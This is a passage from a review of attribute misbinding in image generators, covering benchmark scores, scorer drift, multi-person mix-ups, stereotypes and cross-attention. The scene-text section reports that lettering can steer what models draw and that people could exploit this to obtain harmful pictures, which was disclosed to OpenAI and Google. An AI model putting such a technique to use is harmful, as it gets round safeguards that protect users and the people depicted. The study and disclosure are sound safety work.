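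In the first GenEval results, from 2023, models were much better at colouring one object than two. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got the colour of a single object right in 85% of pictures, but only 17% of its pictures passed the binding test, in which the prompt gives each of two objects a colour. The best model, IF-XL, reached 35%. Many of the failures were probably omissions, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both objects in only 51% of pictures even when the prompt named two objects without colours. But Ghosh and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more prone to swapping colours than IF-XL.

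The other older standard, T2I-CompBench++, has 8,000 prompts in eight categories. Three of these test attributes, namely colour, texture and shape. Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity and Beyond*, ran six openly available models on both benchmarks. These are the results for four of them, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Model | Colour (T2I-CompBench++) | Texture (T2I-CompBench++) | Shape (T2I-CompBench++) | Colour binding (GenEval) |
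|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (2023) | 0.593 | 0.519 | 0.466 | 0.210 |
| Flux-Dev (2024) | 0.746 | 0.644 | 0.482 | 0.470 |
| Infinity-2B (2024) | 0.741 | 0.636 | 0.480 | 0.590 |
| Infinity-8B (2025) | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0.604 | 0.765 |

Shape was the hardest of the three attributes for all six models. Infinity-8B is the best model on both benchmarks and SDXL is one of the weakest, but scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable. SDXL scores 0.593 for colour on one and 0.210 on the other, so neither score can be used as the rate of misbinding that a user would see.

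A fixed scorer also becomes less accurate as image generators change. When GenEval appeared, its verdicts matched human judgment for 83% of pictures, while people matched one another for 88%. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight models and more than 23,000 human judgments. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 44.8% overall on GenEval and 42.5% with human judges, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) scored 75.4% on GenEval and 93.1% with human judges. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and newer models' pictures looked less and less like them. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, also known as evaluator drift.

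The drift hid that the test had become too easy. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, as many services now do, the four newest image models all scored at least 94.8% by human judgment. The benchmark was saturated, meaning it could hardly distinguish between good models any more. Papers continued to report gains of two or three percentage points on GenEval, far less than its error on recent models.

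A benchmark failure may be a mistake by the scorer rather than a misbinding. With expanded prompts, GenEval failed 17.9% of Gemini's pictures and people failed 3.3%, so at least four in five of GenEval's failures must have been scorer mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for improving image generators, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted a similar share, 190 of them (83.7%). That audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many bad pictures passed. Both figures cover all six of GenEval's tasks, so the share for colour binding alone may differ.

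Benchmarks that use question answering can still drift. Kamath and colleagues used three generations of one vision-language model as judges. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each generation judged images from generators older than itself well, but was less reliable on images from newer ones. Splitting the prompt into atoms reduced this decline, though Kamath and colleagues warn that it might return over a longer period.

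### Scores on harder prompts

GenEval 2 is the replacement that Kamath and colleagues built. Its 800 prompts have from three to ten atoms, with a hundred prompts at each level. Templates combine objects and attributes at random, which produces requests like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". For half of the benchmark, people ticked off every atom that a picture got right. This gives one of the best available measures of attributes alone:

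| Model | Objects correct | Attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 30.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74.1% | 42.4% |
| Flux.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% |

The two best models almost never leave out an object, so omission explains few of their attribute errors. Kamath and colleagues report that many attribute errors occur when prompts give different attributes to different objects, which suggests misbinding, where a model attaches an attribute to the wrong object. If a model gets each attribute right 91.4% of the time and errors are independent, about one in four pictures made from a prompt with three attributes would have at least one wrong.

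Entirely correct pictures become rare as prompts grow:

| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 58% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Flux.1-dev | 48% | 28% | 16% | 26% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable because each added atom is another chance to fail. Gemini got 84.4% of all atoms right. If errors were independent and equally likely for every atom, 60% of three-atom pictures and 18% of ten-atom pictures would be fully correct. The real figures were 58% and 4%, so long prompts do worse than this calculation predicts. Binding errors can't explain all of the decline, because a ten-atom prompt has at most three objects and three attributes. At least four of its atoms are therefore counts or relations, and Gemini got only about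 70% of counts and positions right.

GenEval++, another set of harder prompts, tests colour with less of this mixture. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several models on both GenEval++ and the original GenEval. BAGEL falls from 0.63 on GenEval's colour-binding prompts to 0.325 on the harder colour prompts, Janus-Pro-7B from 0.66 to 0.45, and Flux.1 Dev from 0.45 to 0.35. When the prompts specify numbers of objects as well as colours, BAGEL scores 0.25, Janus-Pro-7B 0.125 and Flux.1 Dev 0.15.

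Published scores for newer models often combine all the atoms. In *UniEvo-VL* (September 2026), Wu, Xing and colleagues reported GenEval 2 results for Qwen-Image-2512, an update of Qwen-Image, before they trained it further. It got 81.69% of atoms right, with Gemini as the judge, and its Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts was 32.58 out of 100. Qwen-Image-2.1, which they describe as the stronger model, averaged 13.30 over three runs. Such a low score for the stronger model may reflect the settings they used as much as the model's ability. Neither result shows how many errors involved attributes.

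SANEval does report attributes separately for six commercial models from 2024 and 2025. It has about 5,000 simple prompts built from templates and 250 hard, human-written prompts that include metaphors, crowded scenes and unusual combinations.

| Model | Colour, simple | Colour, hard | Shape, simple | Shape, hard | Texture, simple | Texture, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
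| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Nano Banana | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Colour scores fell for every model on the hard prompts, and GPT Image 1's fell by almost half. The pattern for shape and texture is less regular, perhaps because there are only 50 hard prompts for each kind of attribute.

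SANEval's absolute scores are not very reliable. It gave Nano Banana a colour score of 0.59, but on GenEval 2 people marked 91.4% of attributes correct for the same model, under the name Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. SANEval's prompts are different and can name up to fifteen objects, but that hardly explains such a low score. Pramanik and colleagues also had four people rate 500 pictures from 1 to 5. The correlation between SANEval's scores and the ratings was 0.222, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and it dropped to 0.104 when they stopped rounding the average ratings. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ had correlations of about zero on the same pictures. An audit of SANEval's detector found that 96.58% of the objects it reported were right. False detections are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores, but the audit didn't count objects that the detector missed.

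Soft-TIFA did much better in its own validation. Given one correct and one incorrect picture, it would rank the correct one higher about 94.5% of the time. People in that study checked pictures atom by atom, which is close to what Soft-TIFA measures, whereas the SANEval raters gave a general impression. Part of the difference between the two scorers may therefore come from how each team asked people to judge the pictures.

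### Lettering that changes the scene

Recent image generators can write legible text on signs, posters and screens, so attributes can now leak from that text into the rest of the image. If a prompt describes a bus station with a sign reading "A brown leather suitcase by the door", those words should appear only on the sign. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, published in October 2026, shows that the model often draws the suitcase in the bus station as well.

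The researchers tested this with 60 goals, each a visual change that the lettering might cause. Half were local, such as adding a dog or putting a bright red jacket on a person, and half affected the whole picture, such as adding heavy fog. Eight of the local goals involved attributes. The researchers worded each goal in three ways, for example "a dog in the scene", "there is a dog in this image" and "create a dog". They placed each wording in two scenes, one where the change would be plausible and one where it would be less plausible. That made six requests per goal and 360 pictures per model.

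The main comparison keeps the scene the same and changes only the lettering. If a model treated the words only as text to write on the sign, changing them would leave the rest of the picture much the same. The researchers also generated each scene with neutral text or a made-up word on the sign, to check whether the dog would have appeared anyway.

A judge that could read the sign might report a dog because of the word alone. To prevent this, text-recognition software first located the lettering and blurred it, and if the words were still readable, covered them with a flat colour. A vision-language model then answered two questions about the masked picture. One was whether the dog was present, and the other was whether there was visual evidence of a dog apart from any writing. The score for a picture is the average of the two answers:

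leakage score = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

Each s runs from 0 (a confident no) to 1 (a confident yes), and a score above 0.5 counts as leakage. Two of the researchers checked the method by rating 1,440 pictures. Their ratings confirmed 97.4% of the pictures that the software counted as leakage, and the software found 82.1% of the cases they found, so it is more likely to miss leakage than to report it falsely. None of the comparison scores exceeded 0.5.

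The study reports both the average over all requests and the best of the six attempts at each goal, where "best" means the most leakage:

| Model | Average score | Average of best-of-six scores | Goals that leaked at least once | Attribute goals that leaked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.727 | 0.962 | 98.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.669 | 0.955 | 98.3% | 8 of 8 |
| FLUX-2-dev | 0.644 | 0.918 | 95.0% | 7 of 8 |
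| Qwen-Image | 0.535 | 0.893 | 91.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.379 | 0.755 | 78.3% | 7 of 8 |
| LongCat | 0.382 | 0.689 | 71.7% | 7 of 8 |

The percentages are high partly because each goal had six chances to produce a leak. A model that leaked on 30% of single requests would leak at least once in six independent attempts 88% of the time. The average score is a better guide for someone who makes one request. It is still high for the two commercial models, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and much lower for Z-Image-Turbo and LongCat.

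Everyday signs would probably cause less trouble than these averages suggest, because the lettering in the study describes a picture or gives an instruction, while real signs more often carry a name, a price or a warning. Some of the leakage is also arguably what a user would want. If a prompt asks for a documentary shot with the subtitle "A drone soaring above a mountain landscape", drawing the drone is reasonable because subtitles often describe what is on the screen. Leakage is more clearly an error when the text is an instruction on a stadium scoreboard to give someone a yellow safety helmet, because nothing about a scoreboard implies that people nearby obey it.

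Leakage was most common for objects, attributes, interactions, settings and overall appearance, and less common for exact counts. Inability to draw what the lettering described does not fully explain this pattern, because the four openly available models achieved the goals 96.9% of the time when the researchers put them directly into the scene description, including every attribute goal. Leakage was also higher when the scene suited the lettering. The researchers found that people could exploit the effect to obtain harmful pictures, and reported this to OpenAI and Google.

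A model may draw a dog in the scene when it fails to write "dog" on the sign, but also when it writes the word correctly. Among the strongest cases of leakage from the openly available models, the key word was missing in 34%, misspelled in 43% and correct in only 24%. In the strongest cases from the commercial models, it was correct 92% of the time, so better lettering will not necessarily fix the problem.

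The evidence on mechanism comes from FLUX-2-dev, whose inner workings can be inspected. Its text encoder produces numbers that cover both the lettering and the scene. The researchers divided these numbers into three blocks and set one block at a time to zero. Zeroing the last block did the most damage both to the lettering and to the match between picture and text, so the information for writing a word and for drawing its meaning seems to lie largely in the same place.

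Timing also plays a part, because the dog can take shape before the word is legible. In 126 test requests, the resemblance between the scene and the meaning of the lettering peaked at about step 20 of the generation process, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. In the leaking pictures that the researchers examined, attention linked the word to the area that became the dog, whereas in pictures without leakage it stayed on the letters. These pictures are a few selected examples from one model, and this link could accompany the leakage without causing it.

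### A green kite counts as much as a misplaced wound

All these benchmarks measure how often models make mistakes, but not how serious the mistakes are. Two image generators that each misplace one attribute in ten would get the same score, even if one turns kites green and the other moves stage blood from a prop knife to a bystander's face. A benchmark score is therefore no evidence about the middle factor, the share of misbindings that do harm.

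The choice of words widens this gap. GenEval 2 has forty objects, of which twenty are animals and none are people. Its eighteen attributes are colours, patterns and materials, with no injuries, restraints or ethnicities, so no error on this benchmark could defame anyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 8.6% of attributes wrong, compared with 14.4% for Qwen-Image, a reduction of 40%. That improvement may be limited to the kinds of objects and animals in the benchmark, which doesn't test whether Gemini also puts handcuffs on the wrong person less often.

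Random combinations don't test another source of harm, the tendency of models to revert to familiar arrangements. When a picture shows people, those arrangements can be stereotypes. A metal flamingo beside a green bagel has no familiar version for the model to revert to. *GenColorBench* comes closer to testing this, since it found that models have more trouble colouring things with a strong usual colour, such as yellow bananas. A similar test with people would need prompts that request roles that conflict with the usual ones.

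Scoring people is also technically harder. Kites and bears are easy to tell apart, but a detector may label a mayor and a magician simply as two men. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that their attribute scorer may not clearly distinguish several objects of the same kind, such as green chairs and red chairs in one picture. That is a serious weakness for prompts about two people, which other tests such as MultiBind cover.

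Researchers could add a measure of severity to the existing benchmarks with few changes. GenEval's software already records which colour it found on which object, so they could label each error as harmless, embarrassing or defamatory and report the three rates separately. Nearly all errors on the current prompts would count as harmless, though.

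## Experiments with several people in one picture

Misplaced attributes can do the most damage in pictures of several people, because they can defame someone, as in the example of the handcuffed mayor, or reproduce a stereotype. A misplaced face can do the same harm as a misplaced garment. If a user asks for a picture of a lawyer visiting a client in prison, the lawyer will look like a convict whether the model puts the prison uniform on the lawyer or gives the client the lawyer's face.

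Good results with objects don't guarantee good results with people. In side-by-side examples from *WeGenBench* (2026) with several entities in a picture, GPT-Image-2 and Hunyuan gave each entity the right colours and materials. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can transfer a feature from a reference picture, and the models did substantially worse when the feature was a person's outfit, hairstyle, makeup, pose or expression. GPT-Image-1.5 usually transferred the feature as asked, but often changed things it should have left alone. Going from two reference pictures to four lowered the average score by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

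### Rebuilding a photograph from its parts

The most detailed test of mix-ups between people dates from March 2026. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBind*, started from 508 real photographs of two, three or four people, 1,527 people in all, and took each photograph apart:

1. Software cut out each person. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro then redrew them standing upright with a standard expression, which gave one reference picture per person.
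2. Nano Banana Pro also removed everyone from the photograph and filled in the background.
3. A language model described the scene in detail, and a program turned the description into a prompt with a separate passage for each person, labelled "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on. The prompts average 474 words.

The model under test receives the reference pictures, the empty background and the prompt, and has to recreate the original photograph. It should take faces and clothing from the reference pictures, and poses and expressions from the prompt.

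The scoring software finds the people in the new picture and pairs them with the people in the photograph, normally by their order from left to right. It then compares the face, appearance (mainly clothing and hair), pose and expression of every drawn person with those of every photographed person. Each comparison gives a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

Raw scores would be misleading, because some people look alike to begin with. Two men in dark suits have similar clothing even if the model makes no mistake. Tian and colleagues therefore subtract the similarity that already existed in the photograph:

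Δ = S_gen − S_gt

S_gen lists the similarities between the drawn and photographed people, and S_gt lists the similarities among the photographed people. Δ shows only what the model changed.

In this example, which uses an invented number, the mayor's and the magician's outfits have a similarity of 0.55 in the photograph. In the generated picture, the mayor wears something close to the magician's tailcoat.

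| Δ for appearance | Compared with the photographed mayor | Compared with the photographed magician |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn mayor | 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30 | 0.75 − 0.55 = +0.20 |
| Drawn magician | 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05 | 0.85 − 1.00 = −0.15 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how much less each man looks like himself. The other two cells show whether each man looks more like the other. The drawn mayor's resemblance to himself fell by 0.30, and his resemblance to the magician rose by 0.20.

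The researchers used two thresholds to classify these numbers. To set them, they had people judge, for 3,664 pairs, whether a drawn person still matched the right original or looked confused with the wrong one. They then chose the thresholds that best reproduced these judgments. For appearance, a person still counts as himself if Δ is at least −0.366, and as confused with someone else if Δ is at least 0.112. The mayor passes both thresholds, so he matches both men, while the magician matches only himself.

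Tian and colleagues distinguish four error patterns:

| Pattern | Rule | Example with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A drawn person matches nobody in the photograph | The mayor wears something new |
| Swap | Someone matches the wrong person, and all matches are one to one | The men exchange outfits |
| Dominance | Everyone in the picture matches the same single person | Both men wear the tailcoat |
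| Blending | A drawn person matches two or more people | The mayor's outfit mixes both |

Drift is a loss of quality rather than misbinding, because no one in the picture has taken on another person's attribute. In the other three patterns, features appear on the wrong person.

The categories can overlap. The worked example is a case of blending, but it also counts as dominance because both drawn men match the magician. If the mayor's similarity to himself had been 0.60 instead of 0.70, his Δ would have been −0.40, and the picture would have counted as dominance alone. A picture can also count as a swap without a full exchange, for example if the mayor takes the magician's outfit and the magician wears something new.

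### Results for six models

The researchers tested three commercial models (Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5) and three openly available ones. These are the percentages of pictures with each pattern:

| Model | Face blending | Face swap | Face dominance | Appearance blending | Appearance swap | Appearance dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 25.3 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
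| GPT-Image-1.5 | 24.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 53.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15.8 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 31.5 | 17.1 | 11.7 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 26.5 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 12.8 |

The two best models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, rarely mixed up clothing but blended faces in about a quarter of their pictures. The share of people affected was lower, about 13% for each model, because a picture counted if even one person's face was confused with someone else's.

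The next table gives the percentage of people each model got right, meaning that they matched themselves and nobody else. The last column shows how many faces drifted.

| Model | Face right | Appearance right | Pose right | Expression right | Face drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 95.4 | 68.0 | 95.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 4.9 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6 | 91.8 | 60.7 | 93.9 | 5.3 |
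| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 38.7 | 78.0 | 59.1 | 87.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 68.1 | 20.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 27.5 |

Seedream 4.5 seldom loses a face, but it spreads facial features from one person to another. HunyuanImage-3.0 blends faces the least of the six models, but only because it preserves them so poorly that nearly half resemble nobody in the photograph. This error carries less risk of defamation than Seedream's, since viewers would not link a stranger's face to anyone in particular.

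Errors in expression are closest to misbinding in the strict sense, because the prompt assigns expressions in words. Expressions almost never drifted, but even the three commercial models blended them between people in 9% to 14% of pictures, and OmniGen2 did so in 50%. In a picture of a funeral, a smile that spreads from a child to the widow could be hurtful, though most such errors would be harmless. Poses, by contrast, were often wrong, but seldom because the model had copied someone else's.

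Much of this did not show up in ordinary measures of picture quality. On a standard measure of overall similarity to the photograph, Seedream 4.5 scored 0.85, second to Nano Banana Pro's 0.87, although it blended faces twice as often. HunyuanImage-3.0 was best at putting people in the right places and second best on a common measure of realism. A developer who looked only at these scores would not know that Seedream 4.5 and HunyuanImage-3.0 had serious problems with faces.

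### How far the percentages can be trusted

The thresholds affect every figure in these tables. For faces, the lower threshold is −0.911, so a drawn face counts as the right person's with a similarity of only 0.09. Nano Banana Pro's faces had an average similarity of 0.34. Many of the photographs are small, with a typical longer side of 500 pixels, which probably makes faces hard to compare. So a person's friends might not recognize a face that counts as right.

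The software also makes mistakes. Given one pair that people had judged confused and one that they had not, it ranked the confused pair higher 90% of the time for appearance, 85% for faces, 74% for expressions and 71% for poses, where guessing would give 50%. A picture of three people involves six comparisons between different people, so even a small error rate can affect many pictures. If the software wrongly found blending in 4% of these comparisons, independently of one another, about 22% of three-person pictures with perfect faces would count as blended. Some of the blending in the two best models could therefore be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for Seedream's 53.7%.

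Using a vision-language model to judge the pictures, as several object benchmarks do, would have given worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both less accurate than the specialised software at spotting confusion in all four respects, and GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on poses.

Pairing people from left to right can also count layout errors as swaps. If a model draws the right people in the wrong order, the software records a swap even though each person has their own face and clothes. The prompt specifies where people stand, so the wrong order is still an error. Such layout errors may explain part of the high swap rates for Qwen-Image-Edit and OmniGen2, which are similar for faces and appearance.

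Most of the reference pictures came from Nano Banana Pro, which was also one of the models under test. To check for favouritism, Tian and colleagues took a subset with about 250 people and had GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5 make new reference pictures for it. The percentage of pictures with blended faces changed as follows:

| Model under test | References by Nano Banana Pro | References by GPT-Image-1.5 | References by Seedream 4.5 |
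|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 51.3 | 36.7 | 40.5 |

Seedream remained the worst of the three, so favouritism doesn't explain its ranking. But its rate fell by more than a quarter when GPT-Image-1.5 made the references, so the 53.7% rate depends partly on how the researchers prepared the test.

*MultiBind* also doesn't show how often a model would put the prison uniform on the lawyer, because it takes clothing from reference pictures, whereas an ordinary user describes it in words. Like the object benchmarks, *MultiBind* doesn't measure how serious an error is.

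### Larger groups

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (Borse, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, shows how results change as the number of people in a picture grows from one to five. It combines 125 prompts with 5,550 reference photographs of faces, balanced by ethnicity and gender, to make 1,800 test cases. Everyone does the same thing in the simple prompts, while the complex ones describe people doing different things, such as five carol singers, two of whom hold song books.

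These are the results for four of the models, all out of 100:

| Model | Correct number of people | Similarity of faces | Actions in complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 87.9 | 28.8 | 91.1 |
| OmniGen | 60.5 | 49.4 | 71.3 |
| UniPortrait | 58.5 | 44.2 | 67.2 |
| FastComposer | 31.2 | 12.2 | 41.2 |

No model did well at everything. GPT-Image-1 was the best at drawing the right number of people doing the right things, but they often didn't look like the people in the reference photographs. OmniGen preserved faces better but made more mistakes with the rest of the picture. Faces looked less like the references with each added person. When the number of people rose from two to five, face similarity fell from 31.8 to 24.9 for GPT-Image-1 and from 15.3 to 5.9 for FastComposer.

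Models also miscount people when they work from text alone, without reference photographs. Flux drew the right number in 67% of pictures meant to show three people and 46% of those meant to show five. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 25% and 7%. A missing person is an omission, but it makes binding harder to judge, because that person's attributes must either disappear too or go to somebody else.

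This benchmark can detect blended faces but not a face in the wrong role. Its software pairs generated faces with reference faces in whatever way gives the highest total similarity. Its questions about actions check whether two people are holding song books, but not which two. A model that swapped the lawyer's and the prisoner's faces would lose no points. *MultiBind* avoids this problem by fixing in advance who should be where.

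Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models*, found that people can deliberately trigger attribute misbinding in models that preserve a person's face. However, the resulting pictures, including unsafe ones, also scored well on average for matching their prompts, so the study did not isolate misbinding as the cause of the unsafe content.

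### Stereotypes in pairs

The tests so far count mix-ups but don't measure whether they favour one arrangement over another. In 2024, Wan and Chang studied which arrangements DALL-E 3 produced more often. They listed twenty occupations that people stereotypically associate with men and twenty associated with women. They then requested every pairing across the two lists, in both orders, with prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right", for a total of 800 prompts. Three people judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine.

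The stereotype score is the percentage of figures that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. The overall rise from 10 for people drawn alone to 47 for pairs conceals a difference between the two groups of jobs:

| Type of job | Score when drawn alone | Score when drawn in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | −30 (about 35% men) | 50 (about 75% men) |
| Stereotypically female | 50 (75% women) | 45 (about 73% women) |

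Nearly all of the change came from the stereotypically male jobs. When DALL-E 3 drew a CEO or a mechanic alone, it drew a woman more often than not, but when it drew one of them next to an assistant or a secretary, it usually drew a man. This is possibly because the system's prompt rewriting added variety more reliably to pictures of one person than to pictures of two, but that is a guess. The score rose from about 5 to 19 in a second experiment, which paired senior and junior roles within one field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant.

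Wan and Chang also tried to remove the bias. They first added a clause to the prompt saying that anyone can hold either job regardless of gender. This lowered the score from 92 to 26 for the ten most stereotyped occupations, but for senior and junior roles it reversed the stereotype, moving the score from 19 to −11. A more elaborate method, FairCritic, worked better. It uses a vision-language model to assess whether several pictures are biased as a group and to generate guidance for the next round. FairCritic lowered the score from 47 to 2 for occupations and from 19 to 5 for senior and junior roles.

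Overshooting also occurs in pictures of a single occupation. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested prompts that asked for diversity in such pictures. DALL-E 3 then drew only women as CEOs and software engineers, and Grok-2 often did the same for CEOs, software engineers and teachers. In a picture of two people, a correction must also reach the right person. According to *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), earlier methods tend to apply one correction to the whole scene instead of adjusting each person separately.

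A stereotype score near zero means that men and women balance out over many pictures, but a user who asks for a female CEO and a male assistant may still not get them.

### A hat that changes the person under it

An attribute can influence a picture even when it is on the right person. In *How Bias Binds* (November 2025), Li, Chang and Chen examined this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. They started with prompts for one person in an occupation and added something to wear or carry, such as a scarf, a briefcase or a hat in one of seven colours. They generated 200 pictures for each occupation.

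Their measure of bias is 0 when men and women appear equally often, and rises as one gender dominates. A scarf raised the bias for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase lowered it for secretaries. Hat colour also affected the bias. Black hats increased it for designers, and blue hats did so for physicians, perhaps because surgical caps are often blue. Green hats increased it for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) similarly found that "pink" was among the words that led a model to draw women.

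None of this is misbinding, because the prompts left gender open and the hat was usually where it belonged. But it suggests that a misplaced attribute could change other attributes too. If a pink hat moves from one person to another, the second person's apparent gender may change with it. Li and colleagues did not test this, since each of their prompts described only one person.

The team then compared three existing methods for reducing bias with one of their own. Their combined score rewards both an even split of men and women and a good match between picture and prompt:

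combined score = 2 × (1 − bias) × match / ((1 − bias) + match)

| Method | Occupation alone | Occupation with something worn or carried |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| SelfDisc | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| DGDebias | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| FairQueue | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The team's own method | 0.80 | 0.75 |

SelfDisc and DGDebias reduced the bias only slightly on average, and were less effective when the prompt included an accessory. FairQueue almost eliminated the bias but damaged the pictures. Many of the people showed no sign of their profession, and the doctors looked like the assistants. The team's own method removes the part of each word's numerical representation that is associated with one gender. If the picture starts to favour one gender during generation, the method adds back small amounts of the part associated with the other. It reduced the average bias to 0.04 with little loss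 of accuracy.

The numbers only partly support the team's argument that accessories stop these corrections from working. FairQueue's score went up when the prompt included an accessory. But when no correction was applied, the model's average bias was 0.69 whether or not the prompt included an accessory, so the hats and scarves shifted bias between occupations without increasing the average.

The side effects matter more for this topic than the averages. When DGDebias corrected pictures of an assistant in an orange hat for bias, it gave one woman a dark hat and orange clothes, putting the colour on the wrong item. Li and colleagues also report that some corrected pictures triggered Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter, even though the prompts were harmless. These individual examples show that correcting for bias can introduce binding errors, but they don't show how often either problem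 occurs.

### Do errors fall at random?

If misbinding were random, a model would swap the genders as often when asked for a female CEO and a male assistant as when asked for a male CEO and a female assistant. Clearly more swaps with the first prompt would show that errors lean towards the stereotype. None of the experiments in this section made that comparison. Wan and Chang did not specify gender, so they measured what DALL-E 3 draws by default. *MultiBind* records who took on whose features, but its published rates do not separate the errors by gender, ethnicity or role.

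Malakouti and Kovashka's animals, Alenichev's doctors and the "Asian" violinist are indirect evidence that models lean toward familiar combinations. A strong default probably works the same way. When the link between a word and the person or thing it describes is weak, the model's defaults have more influence on the result.

Those habits don't always match the stereotype for the job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) analysed 8,000 pictures of people in twenty occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of all the pictures, and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. Such a model might turn a requested female nurse into a man, against the stereotype. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six openly available models on hospital professions and found that Qwen-Image and SDXL drew mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in most roles. Errors are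 therefore unlikely to be random, but their direction probably depends on the model as well as the prompt.

A model can also follow every stated attribute and still produce a stereotype. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked several image generators for separate pictures of a man and a woman in the same job. In the examples they show, each person has the requested gender, but the man works while the woman poses for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an existing method for reducing bias, left the woman posing or idle in every pair. A binding test that checked only gender and occupation would pass all of these pictures.

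## What attention maps show about where an attribute goes

A benchmark can count misplaced attributes, but it can't show how the model misplaced them. Researchers who have the model's code and parameters can record how strongly each region of a picture draws on each word of the prompt during generation, and display the result as an attention map. If the region that becomes the mayor draws heavily on "handcuffed", that may help explain the handcuffs on his wrists, but it often isn't the full explanation. An attribute can become linked to the wrong thing before the image-making network receives the prompt, and a pattern of attention that matches an error can accompany it without causing it.

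### From scores to weights

Older image generators link words to regions through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

- Q, the queries, is a table with one row of numbers for each region of the picture.
- K, the keys, has one row for each word. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (K with its rows and columns exchanged) compares every region with every word and gives each pair a score.
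- d is the length of each row in Q and K. Longer rows tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d compensates for this.
- Softmax turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.
- V, the values, also has one row for each word. These rows hold the information that the region receives, in proportion to the weights.

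Take the region that is turning into the mayor in "a mayor shaking hands with a handcuffed stage magician". The table uses invented scores for three of the words, after the division by √d:

| Word | Score | Weight | Weight if "handcuffed" scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mayor | 2 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| magician | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| handcuffed | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

At first, nearly a quarter of the information the region receives comes from "handcuffed". Lowering that word's score by two points cuts its share to 4%, and the shares of the other two words rise to make up the difference. *MultiCompose* (Zhang, Zhao and Gao, 2026) builds this kind of change into a generator. In each subject's region, the method lowers the scores of attributes that belong to other subjects.

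Softmax gives even the lowest-scoring token a weight above zero, so the mayor's representation always picks up a little of "handcuffed". *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes attention as "a soft, global mixing process", with nothing to keep a feature in one place or reserve it for one entity.

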